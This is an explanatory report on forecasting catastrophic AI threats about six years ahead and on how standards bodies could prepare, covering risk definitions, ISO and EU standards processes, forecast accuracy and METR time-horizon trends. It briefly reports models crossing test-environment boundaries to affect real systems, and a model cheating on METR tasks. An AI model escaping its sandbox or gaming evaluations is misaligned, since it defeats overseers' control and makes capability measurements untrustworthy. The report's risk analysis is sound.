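# Forecasting catastrophic threats from advanced AI about six years ahead, and how standard-setting bodies could prepare for them

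## What is being forecast, and what do standard-setting bodies do?

Technical standards are agreed documents that set requirements, methods or definitions for a product or activity. Committees of experts write them, often over several years, and manufacturers, regulators and courts use them for years afterwards. A committee that starts work on an artificial intelligence (AI) standard in December 2026 is therefore in effect writing for the systems of about 2032. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, can change a great deal in six years. Some of the harms that researchers fear from it would affect whole societies, and the worst would be permanent. To prepare for them, a committee would need some idea, years ahead, of what might happen and how likely it was.

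### Existential threats, catastrophes and societal-scale harm

An existential threat is a danger that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) grades risks by scope (from one person up to nearly all future generations), severity (from barely noticeable to "crushing") and probability. Existential risks rank highest in scope and severity. Extinction is one of the four classes of existential risk that Bostrom lists. In the other three, humanity survives but stagnates for good, develops in a way that is badly and incurably flawed, or reaches a good position and then ruins it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives another reason not to equate existential catastrophe with extinction. Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually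 whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so what matters is whether the end comes early.

These definitions are awkward for forecasters. A forecast of permanent ruin by 2032 has no clear test, because nobody alive then could confirm that the loss was permanent. Researchers therefore tend to ask forecasters about deaths. From here on, "catastrophe" means harm on a very large scale short of extinction. The threshold varies from study to study, so a probability of catastrophe means little unless the reader knows which one the forecasters used. One forecasting tournament set it at the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Other work sets no threshold. For example, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report by an international group of experts under Chinese leadership, puts "Catastrophic and Existential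 Risks" in a single class.

Societal-scale harm is the widest of the three terms. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) separates harm to individuals from harm to an entire society, and notes a similar division in a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which listed damage to the financial system or the global supply chain separately from damage to individuals. *TASRA* also counts harm to individuals as societal once it is widespread enough. Its example of a societal harm without a culprit is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. People intervened and reversed the damage.

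Critch and Russell then sorted such harms by accountability, using a series of yes-or-no questions: whether one group is answerable for the AI system, whether its creators expected a large effect on society, whether they expected a serious risk, whether they intended harm, and whether they were acting for a state. The answers give six types of risk, from harm that nobody in particular caused to the use of AI as a weapon by governments. The sorting is useful here because standards work better against some types than others. A developer that causes harm by mistake may have had good reason to follow a standard, but a terrorist group has none. When harm arises from the interaction of many companies' systems, it may be unclear who should have followed which standard.

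Four routes to large-scale harm recur in the literature:

- Misuse: people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example to attack computer networks or develop biological weapons.
- Loss of control: AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it.
- Failure of critical systems: errors or attacks spread through power, finance, health care or government services that have come to depend on AI.
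- Concentration of power: a small group uses AI to gain a dominance that nobody else can undo, at the extreme the permanent global totalitarianism that the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page counts as an existential outcome.

The evidence for these routes is uneven. The World Internet Conference's experts found that misuse and failures in critical systems had already done tangible harm, but the conditions that could set off a catastrophe remained poorly understood. The evidence on loss of control has changed fastest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts, stated in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. In November the World Internet Conference cited incidents, disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer, in which models had crossed the boundaries of test environments and affected real systems. These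 incidents fall far short of a lasting loss of control.

The International AI Safety Report uses "systemic risks" to mean risks that follow from the wide use of AI across society, such as disruption of the labour market, whereas the European Union's AI Act uses the term to mean large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

### Three forms of forecast

Forecasts about AI come in three forms. The easiest to check is the probability that something will happen by a given date. In a pilot study described in the International AI Safety Report, researchers asked how likely it was that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, gave 8%. Such forecasts can also be conditional. The estimate was 18% on the assumption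 that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long research projects.

A forecaster may instead give a range of dates for an event, such as an 80% chance that it falls between 2029 and 2045. An 80% range commonly runs from the date by which the event has a 10% chance of having happened to the date by which it has a 90% chance. Such a range can be impossible to give for an event that may never happen. If a forecaster sees only a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe will ever occur, the probability never reaches 50%, so the forecast has no median date, and a "most likely year" would be misleading without the 30%. For catastrophes, it is usually safer to give the probability that the event happens by a set date, such as 2032.

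The last form is a scenario without a probability. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, drew up four for the International AI Safety Report, in which AI progress up to 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The outcomes range from systems that still need much human support and cannot reliably learn new skills to systems that match or surpass people in cognitive work. The OECD judged all four scenarios plausible but did not say how plausible each was. Planners can use such scenarios to check whether a rule would make sense in each of several futures. But nobody can score them for accuracy afterwards, and they do not help a committee with money for only one precaution decide which to choose.

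### What a standard is and who writes it

*The International AI Standards Landscape*, a March 2026 presentation by NIST staff, stresses two parts of the official definition of a standard: it is established by consensus, and a recognised body approves it. Government agencies also publish voluntary guidelines, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but these are not standards in the strict sense.

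The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is the best-known standard-setting body. It dates from 1946, is independent of governments and earns its money mainly by selling its standards. Its members are national standards organisations, which nominate experts to draft the standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does similar work for electrical and electronic technology, and the two run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, which has produced dozens of standards. ISO relies on others to propose standards. *Developing Standards within ISO*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), explains that an industry or other interested group asks its national member for a standard, and the member takes the request to ISO. A threat that has not yet affected any industry therefore has no obvious sponsor.

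Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. This does not require unanimity. ISO puts it into practice through a series of votes. A simple majority of the committee's participating members must approve a new project, and at least five must actively support it and nominate experts. A working group then drafts the text, and the committee comments on it until it agrees. The draft next goes to all of ISO's national members for three months. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against, so if forty countries vote, eleven can send it back. A final two-month ballot applies the same test.

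In Europe the main bodies are CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, which write harmonised standards for the AI Act at the European Commission's request. In the United States private organisations lead, and NIST is one contributor among many. One such organisation, INCITS, has an AI committee that serves as the US advisory group to SC 42. According to INCITS's *AI* page, the committee's officers come from CertientAI, Google, Accenture and Microsoft. In June 2026 INCITS invited participants to a new project on risks specific to frontier AI, including advanced cyber and biological threats, which ANSI announced in *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, supports the project. NIST has also begun to write preliminary texts, called "zero drafts", and hand them to standards bodies to complete. It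 published the first, on documenting AI models and datasets, in July, as ANSI reported in *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026).

A product standard specifies what a system must do or how to test it, as in SC 42's work on performance metrics and software testing. A process standard specifies how an organisation must work. The subcommittee's best-known document, ISO/IEC 42001, is a process standard that sets requirements for how a company manages AI, not for the performance of any particular model. To write a useful product test for the models of 2032, a committee has to guess what those models will be like. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists random behaviour and dependence on data among the reasons why AI is hard to standardise even now. A process standard can require a developer to search for new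 dangers without the committee having to predict them. But it gives a weaker guarantee, since two companies can follow the same procedure and release systems that differ greatly in safety.

### How a voluntary document gains force

Standards are voluntary in themselves, and the strongest pressure to follow them comes from legislation. American lawmakers and agencies often make a private standard binding by referring to it in their rules. In the European Union, the legislature sets general requirements and leaves the detail to standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act describes the next steps: CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act, and if it passes, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume it complies with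 the matching parts of the law unless there is evidence otherwise. A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method is good enough. The Commission first listed a standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, on 19 October 2026, Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

Private parties can give a standard force without legislation. A hospital or a bank can write it into a purchasing contract, and an insurer can make it a condition of cover. After an accident, a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may look at what the accepted standard recommended. Regulators reason similarly. The US Federal Trade Commission has repeatedly implied that following independent standards on AI ethics may help a company show that it obeys the law.

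That last observation comes from O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, who made an influential case for standards in 2022 on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. They wrote about transformative AI, roughly meaning AI that changes society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. They reasoned that to make such systems safe, someone must identify measures that lower the chance of catastrophic failure, and then someone must ensure that leading developers adopt them. Governments usually take the content of safety rules from existing standards, so legislators will probably overlook good AI safety practice if nobody has turned it into standards by the time they act. The work had to begin before the need was obvious, because building or reforming a suitable body would take several years.

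O'Keefe and colleagues did not claim that this was the best way to regulate technology. They listed as drawbacks slow procedures, weak democratic accountability and the risk of capture by industry, whose employees fill many of the seats. Accountability was still a concern in November 2026, when the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness from the organisations that write the AI Act's standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

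Peter Cihon, whose 2019 report had anticipated much of the argument, raised a more basic objection in reply to the post *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*. He agreed with its thrust but said that standards usually spread good practice from the leading companies to the rest and have little influence on the leaders themselves, who are the ones developing frontier AI. Another reader feared that standards would slow the most responsible developers and let a careless one win the race. Both objections are somewhat weaker if a law makes the standard binding on everyone at the frontier, though only within that law's reach. Cihon's point also fits NIST's description of AI standards as "trailing the technology", whereas a standard for a danger expected in 2032 would have to be written ahead of the technology.

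### Why six years

The six-year horizon covers the time to draft a standard, adopt it and use it for a year. An older ISO planning sheet allows three years for a standard by default and two on an accelerated track. The AI Act gives a rough guide to adoption time. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, put the Act's original transition period for high-risk systems at two or three years. On the default track, a committee that began in December 2026 would finish at the end of 2029, and a two-year transition would run to the end of 2031. The first full year of use would be 2032. Legislation can take longer. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and after amendments this year it will take full effect only in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Six years is therefore a planning figure, and a fast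 committee with willing adopters could take less time.

Whether anyone can forecast a threat about six years ahead is a separate question from whether a standard-setting body could act on the forecast. Forecasters might be well calibrated, so that events to which they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, but no committee may be willing to start a project over a 10% chance. A committee might also do useful work with a poor forecast, by choosing precautions that would waste little money or effort if the danger never comes, or by writing a requirement that takes effect only when a trigger (a measurable condition agreed in advance) shows that the danger is close.

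## How accurate have forecasts of AI been over several years?

A standards committee cannot check a forecast for 2032 before acting on it, but it can look at how earlier forecasts turned out. Very few forecasts about AI made six years ahead have been scored. The best evidence comes from a large tournament whose results so far cover about three years. A small study of forecasts about world politics extends to 25 years, and several people have graded published AI scenarios against what later happened.

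### Scoring a probability

If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the cause may be bad judgement or bad luck, and only a run of forecasts can show which. Researchers usually measure such a run with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the probability, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose that in 2022 someone gave a 10% chance that an AI system would pass an exam by 2025. The score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if a system passes and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if none does. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Researchers average the scores over many questions.

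The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance and reports 10% can expect an average score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Reporting 0% or 20% instead worsens the expected score to 0.10.

Forecasters can score well because the questions are easy. If only 2% of the events on a list ever happen, a person who answers 0% every time scores 0.02 without knowing anything about them. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with simple rules, such as assuming that nothing will change or that each trend will continue at its past rate.

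### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) between June and October 2022. It recruited 169 people. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were domain experts, typically from universities, research laboratories or think tanks. The participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some to be resolved within a couple of years and others not until 2100.

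*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a report that draws on the tournament, describes how it worked. Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups to debate. Next they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again before submitting revised forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, to find out whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

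By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
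| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treated as a single yes-or-no event, the Olympiad result gives the superforecasters' 2.3% a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% a score of 0.84. Lower is better, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. A committee that planned around either group's figures in 2022 would have written standards for much weaker systems than the ones it got. However, the four misses are not independent, because language models improved faster than expected across the board, and anyone who misjudged that would probably have missed on all four. The forecasts also closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

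Participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts were therefore more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on both climate questions. Their better result on AI may reflect a general tendency to expect fast technological progress as much as any special insight into AI.

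Over all 38 questions, the two groups did about equally well. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could explain. Expertise and practice did matter, since a sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the third percentile of participants. But individual participants, including superforecasters, did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

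The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because individual errors partly cancel out. But there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the success of these rules partly to the choice of questions. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that kept drifting as before. The no-change rule would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, so its good average performance is no reason to use it there. The case for trend extrapolation is better, and it also suits a committee because anyone can check the calculation.

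Accuracy on these questions was not clearly related to participants' views on extinction, so it is no guide to whose long-run estimates to trust. The test also covers at most three years, half the length of a forecast for 2032. The next questions are due to be resolved in 2030, about eight years after the forecasts were made. One asks whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

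### Evidence at five years and beyond

Few people have a scored track record of longer-range forecasts. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, an analysis of the public forecasting sites PredictionBook and Metaculus, found little data on forecasts made more than about a year ahead. Users of both sites tended to overestimate the probability that events would happen.

The longest careful record comes from world politics. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose later tournaments identified the first superforecasters, asked specialists and well-educated non-specialists about the next five, ten and 25 years. They estimated how likely particular countries were to test and declare a nuclear weapon and, in 1997 only, how likely particular borders were to change. The last of these 25-year forecasts fell due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023),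 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, then calculated Brier scores:

| Question | Years ahead | "No change" rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes | 5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
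| Border changes | 10 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Border changes | 25 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecasts got worse with distance, but at ten and 25 years both groups still beat the no-change rule. They also beat a rule that gave every case the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. Ten years ahead, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 62% to countries that went on to declare a weapon and 4% to those that did not. They also overstated the danger of proliferation less than the non-specialists did. In forecasts about borders, specialists had no advantage. Knowing a subject well seems to help long-range forecasting in some fields but not others, and nobody has established whether it helps with AI.

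There are strong reasons not to rely too heavily on this study. The 1988 round had 13 forecasters and the 1997 round had 34, and they spent roughly a minute on each country. At five years, the horizon closest to the one that matters for 2032 standards, the nuclear result depends on a single event, Pakistan's 1998 tests. The researchers also deliberately chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a chance, which they call "loading the methodological dice", whereas the abilities of frontier AI change fast. The study does refute the claim that nobody can say anything useful about world affairs a decade ahead.

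Tetlock and colleagues also studied how people adjust a forecast to cover a longer period. If an event has the same probability p each year, independently of other years, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A yearly chance of 2% becomes 11.4% over six years. The forecasters raised their estimates for longer periods, but usually by less than the formula gives. Someone who thinks carefully about next year and then adjusts by intuition may well give too low a figure for 2032. The formula itself is doubtful for AI, because it assumes a constant risk, and a danger that depends on what AI systems can do may grow as they improve.

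In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No such attack occurred, so the specialists scored better. Had one occurred by 2007, their average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the other forecasters' 0.73. The specialists' good score may have been partly luck, since we can observe only one outcome.

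For this reason the researchers recommend using the logarithmic score for catastrophes instead. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose a catastrophe occurs after one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are almost equal, at 0.98 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, a much heavier penalty for the person who gave the lower probability.

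### Scenarios and surveys, marked afterwards

In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of how AI might develop. It appeared more than a year before ChatGPT and has a reputation for uncanny accuracy. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) assesses 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024. Of these, 19 were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right, and 7 were wrong. The share of correct predictions fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024.

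Kokotajlo came close in forecasting the amount of computation in the largest training runs of 2024, but wrongly expected the shortage of AI chips to ease that year as new factories opened. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post that otherwise praises the scenario, lists some errors of timing. The scenario had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024, which happened in late 2022, and AI first beating people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, which happened in 2022. The Diplomacy error is the worrying kind for someone writing a standard, because the ability arrived three years earlier than forecast.

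One person marked the predictions in about an hour, mostly by intuition. The predictions carried no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. People went back to this scenario partly because it was already famous for being right, so a fair test would also mark the forgotten scenarios of 2021.

Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027*, erred in the other direction. He and several co-authors published it in 2025, and it describes AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which they published early in 2026, found that measured quantities such as benchmark scores and revenue had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, although most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. Combining the measures differently, by taking a plain average of the individual predictions, gives 75%. Both figures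 show slower progress than predicted, so forecasters cannot correct the XPT's errors simply by expecting everything sooner.

The closest thing to a six-year test of an AI forecasting model comes from the "biological anchors" report, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020. Cotra estimated when developers could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI, using the human brain as one guide to how much they would need. According to a later assessment by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on the *AI 2027* grading, Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become, and so more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But Cotra assumed that better algorithms would add about 30% a year to what a given amount of computing could do, and the true figure was about 200%. The low estimate came mainly from a single paper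 about an image-recognition task on which the easy gains had already been made. Cotra had named this as the least certain part of the model. Several smaller errors shifted the forecast in the same direction, and together they made the final date wrong. A standards committee should therefore ask which one or two inputs most affect a model's forecast and how well anyone has measured them.

Most of the dates that AI researchers forecast in surveys are too far off to score, but one can compare successive surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. A 13-year shift in one year shows that neither date was a stable basis for planning, though not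 which is better. The wording of the question made an even larger difference. When the 2023 survey asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same event, the 50% date was 2116.

Forecasters have predicted AI's test scores more accurately than its effects on the world, even one year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, made forecasts for 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best system reached 40.7%. They underestimated the score on a test of cybersecurity skills by 20 percentage points. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's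 most important problem, about three times the actual share.

One question in that survey bears directly on catastrophic threats. OpenAI rates its own models on how much they could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The forecasters gave a 30% chance that the rating would rise from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Many of them had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, and had overlooked how much a model might help a beginner with known ones. The forecasters were inclined to expect rapid progress, and half of them thought that machines would outdo human workers at everything by 2030. However, the rating is a company's judgement of what its models can do, and no weapon resulted. Almost no forecasts of actual large-scale harm from AI can be scored yet.

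Other year-ahead records are also mixed. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has marked 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks the main claims of a widely read 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. Three claims were on track in mid-2026, and one, that openly available models would fade, was plainly wrong. The other four were too early to judge or had unsettled evidence. Hit counts are hard to interpret because a cautious author can raise the count by predicting what everyone already expects.

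### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems might forecast better than people, and they can answer thousands of questions. The main test of this is *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It asks only about events that have not yet happened, which prevents the common problem of models appearing to predict events that their training data already described. A program draws up a new set of 1,000 questions every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the rest from regularly updated data, such as share prices or counts of protests. In the first round, in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best language model.

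The gap then closed quickly. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model on the benchmark and 0.081 for the superforecasters. A straight-line projection from the data put parity in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with a search for recent news. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

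The straight-line projection was off by only four months. People had mostly expected it to take longer. The statistician Nate Silver had predicted ten to 15 years, though the economist Tyler Cowen had said one or two. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to overtake the benchmark's human baseline in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2033. Those forecasts have not yet been proved wrong, because AI has only drawn level, but their dates look too late.

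The significance of this parity is disputed. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, replied in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise often. Good Judgment also objected that many questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are unlike the novel problems that decision-makers face. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its comparison with the 2024 scores grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

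AI systems may also do well on market questions by copying the current market price, which they are shown. Good Judgment points out that one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the entrants with those prices in August and found that none had clearly beaten them, after allowing for the number of entrants. The top AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so the two may be level partly because both stay near the market price. Most of the threats a standards committee would consider have no active market to provide such a price.

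Shortly before, Metaculus had reached a less favourable verdict on AI in its own contests. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that a team of its best human forecasters outscored a team of the best AI systems in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although in one quarter the margin could have been chance. In May 2026 the human professionals still ranked above every individual model on Metaculus. Those contests are now old by the standards of the field, and the trend is in the same direction on both platforms.

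The Forecasting Research Institute has already launched a dashboard, AIRO, on which AI models estimate the probability of catastrophes as far ahead as 2100, but the evidence from ForecastBench covers much shorter periods. For questions drawn from data, Karger and colleagues ask for forecasts at eight horizons, from seven days to ten years. Because the benchmark began in 2024, only the horizons of up to one year had come due when the institute announced parity. Market questions can run longer, but until one is settled, the benchmark scores each answer by its distance from the crowd's current forecast rather than from the actual outcome. The first three-year forecasts come due in 2027 and the first five-year forecasts in 2029, when a standard begun this month should be nearly finished.

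## How are AI's abilities and harms projected to 2032?

Forecasters usually project harm from AI in two stages. They first estimate what AI systems will be able to do by a given year, then ask how those abilities could cause large-scale damage. The first stage draws on years of measurements, but the second has much less evidence to support it because these harms have not happened. To estimate abilities, forecasters usually start by extrapolating trends, which did at least as well as individual judgement in the 2022 tournament.

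### The time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed rating a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is different from how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the *AI 2027* team called this measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

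To measure the horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it lacks reliable human times, it relies on estimates. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers check the attempts for cheating. Finally, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. One way to write the curve is:

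p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the formula gives one half. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025). Those two points imply a k of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 roughly a one-in-four chance on an eight-hour task. Because success falls gradually with task length, a model may sometimes complete a dangerous task several times longer than its horizon.

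The horizon has grown so fast that METR's test can no longer measure it reliably for the newest models. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

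METR has since lengthened the test to include tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents the new results. The main finding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), is that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

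### Six more years of doubling

If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(72/d) in 72 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days from 2023 onwards and 89 days from 2024 onwards. People usually quote the first as seven months and the second as four. The table applies each rate to an illustrative horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, counting 2,000 hours as a working year. The true starting figure may well be higher.

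| Doubling time | Growth over 72 months | A 16-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 1,250 times | 10 working years |
| 196 days | about 2,300 times | 19 working years |
| 131 days | about 108,000 times | 870 working years |
| 4 months | about 262,000 times | 2,100 working years |
| 89 days | about 26 million times | 206,000 working years |

Forecasts for the end of 2032 differ 200-fold depending on whether the doubling time is four months or seven. Rounding 196 days up to seven months halves the result. METR's range for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days, and forecasts based on the two ends of that range differ more than 100-fold after six years.

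The dates at which models reach a given level vary much less, and a standards committee mostly needs dates. Growing from 16 hours to a full working year takes about seven doublings, which would end around the start of 2031 at seven months each and in the spring of 2029 at four months each. These dates are less than two years apart, and both fall before the end of 2032. The gap is wider for more distant targets: fifteen doublings would end in December 2031 at the faster rate and in September 2035 at the slower one, so a committee's plans for 2032 would depend on which rate was right.

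In projections to 2032, an error in AI's current time horizon matters less than an error in its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. If those times were all too high or all too low by as much as people usually differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. That is just over one doubling, so a projected date would shift by only five to eight months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but lengthening a four-month doubling time by 10% would cut the horizon projected 72 months ahead to about a third.

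### What the measure misses

METR has the weakest data on the longest tasks, which matter most for 2032. The January version of the test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis also affect estimates more as models approach the top of the scale. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

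Even specialists have underestimated the trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March she thought that was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Opus 4.6 could already solve, at least sometimes, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours.

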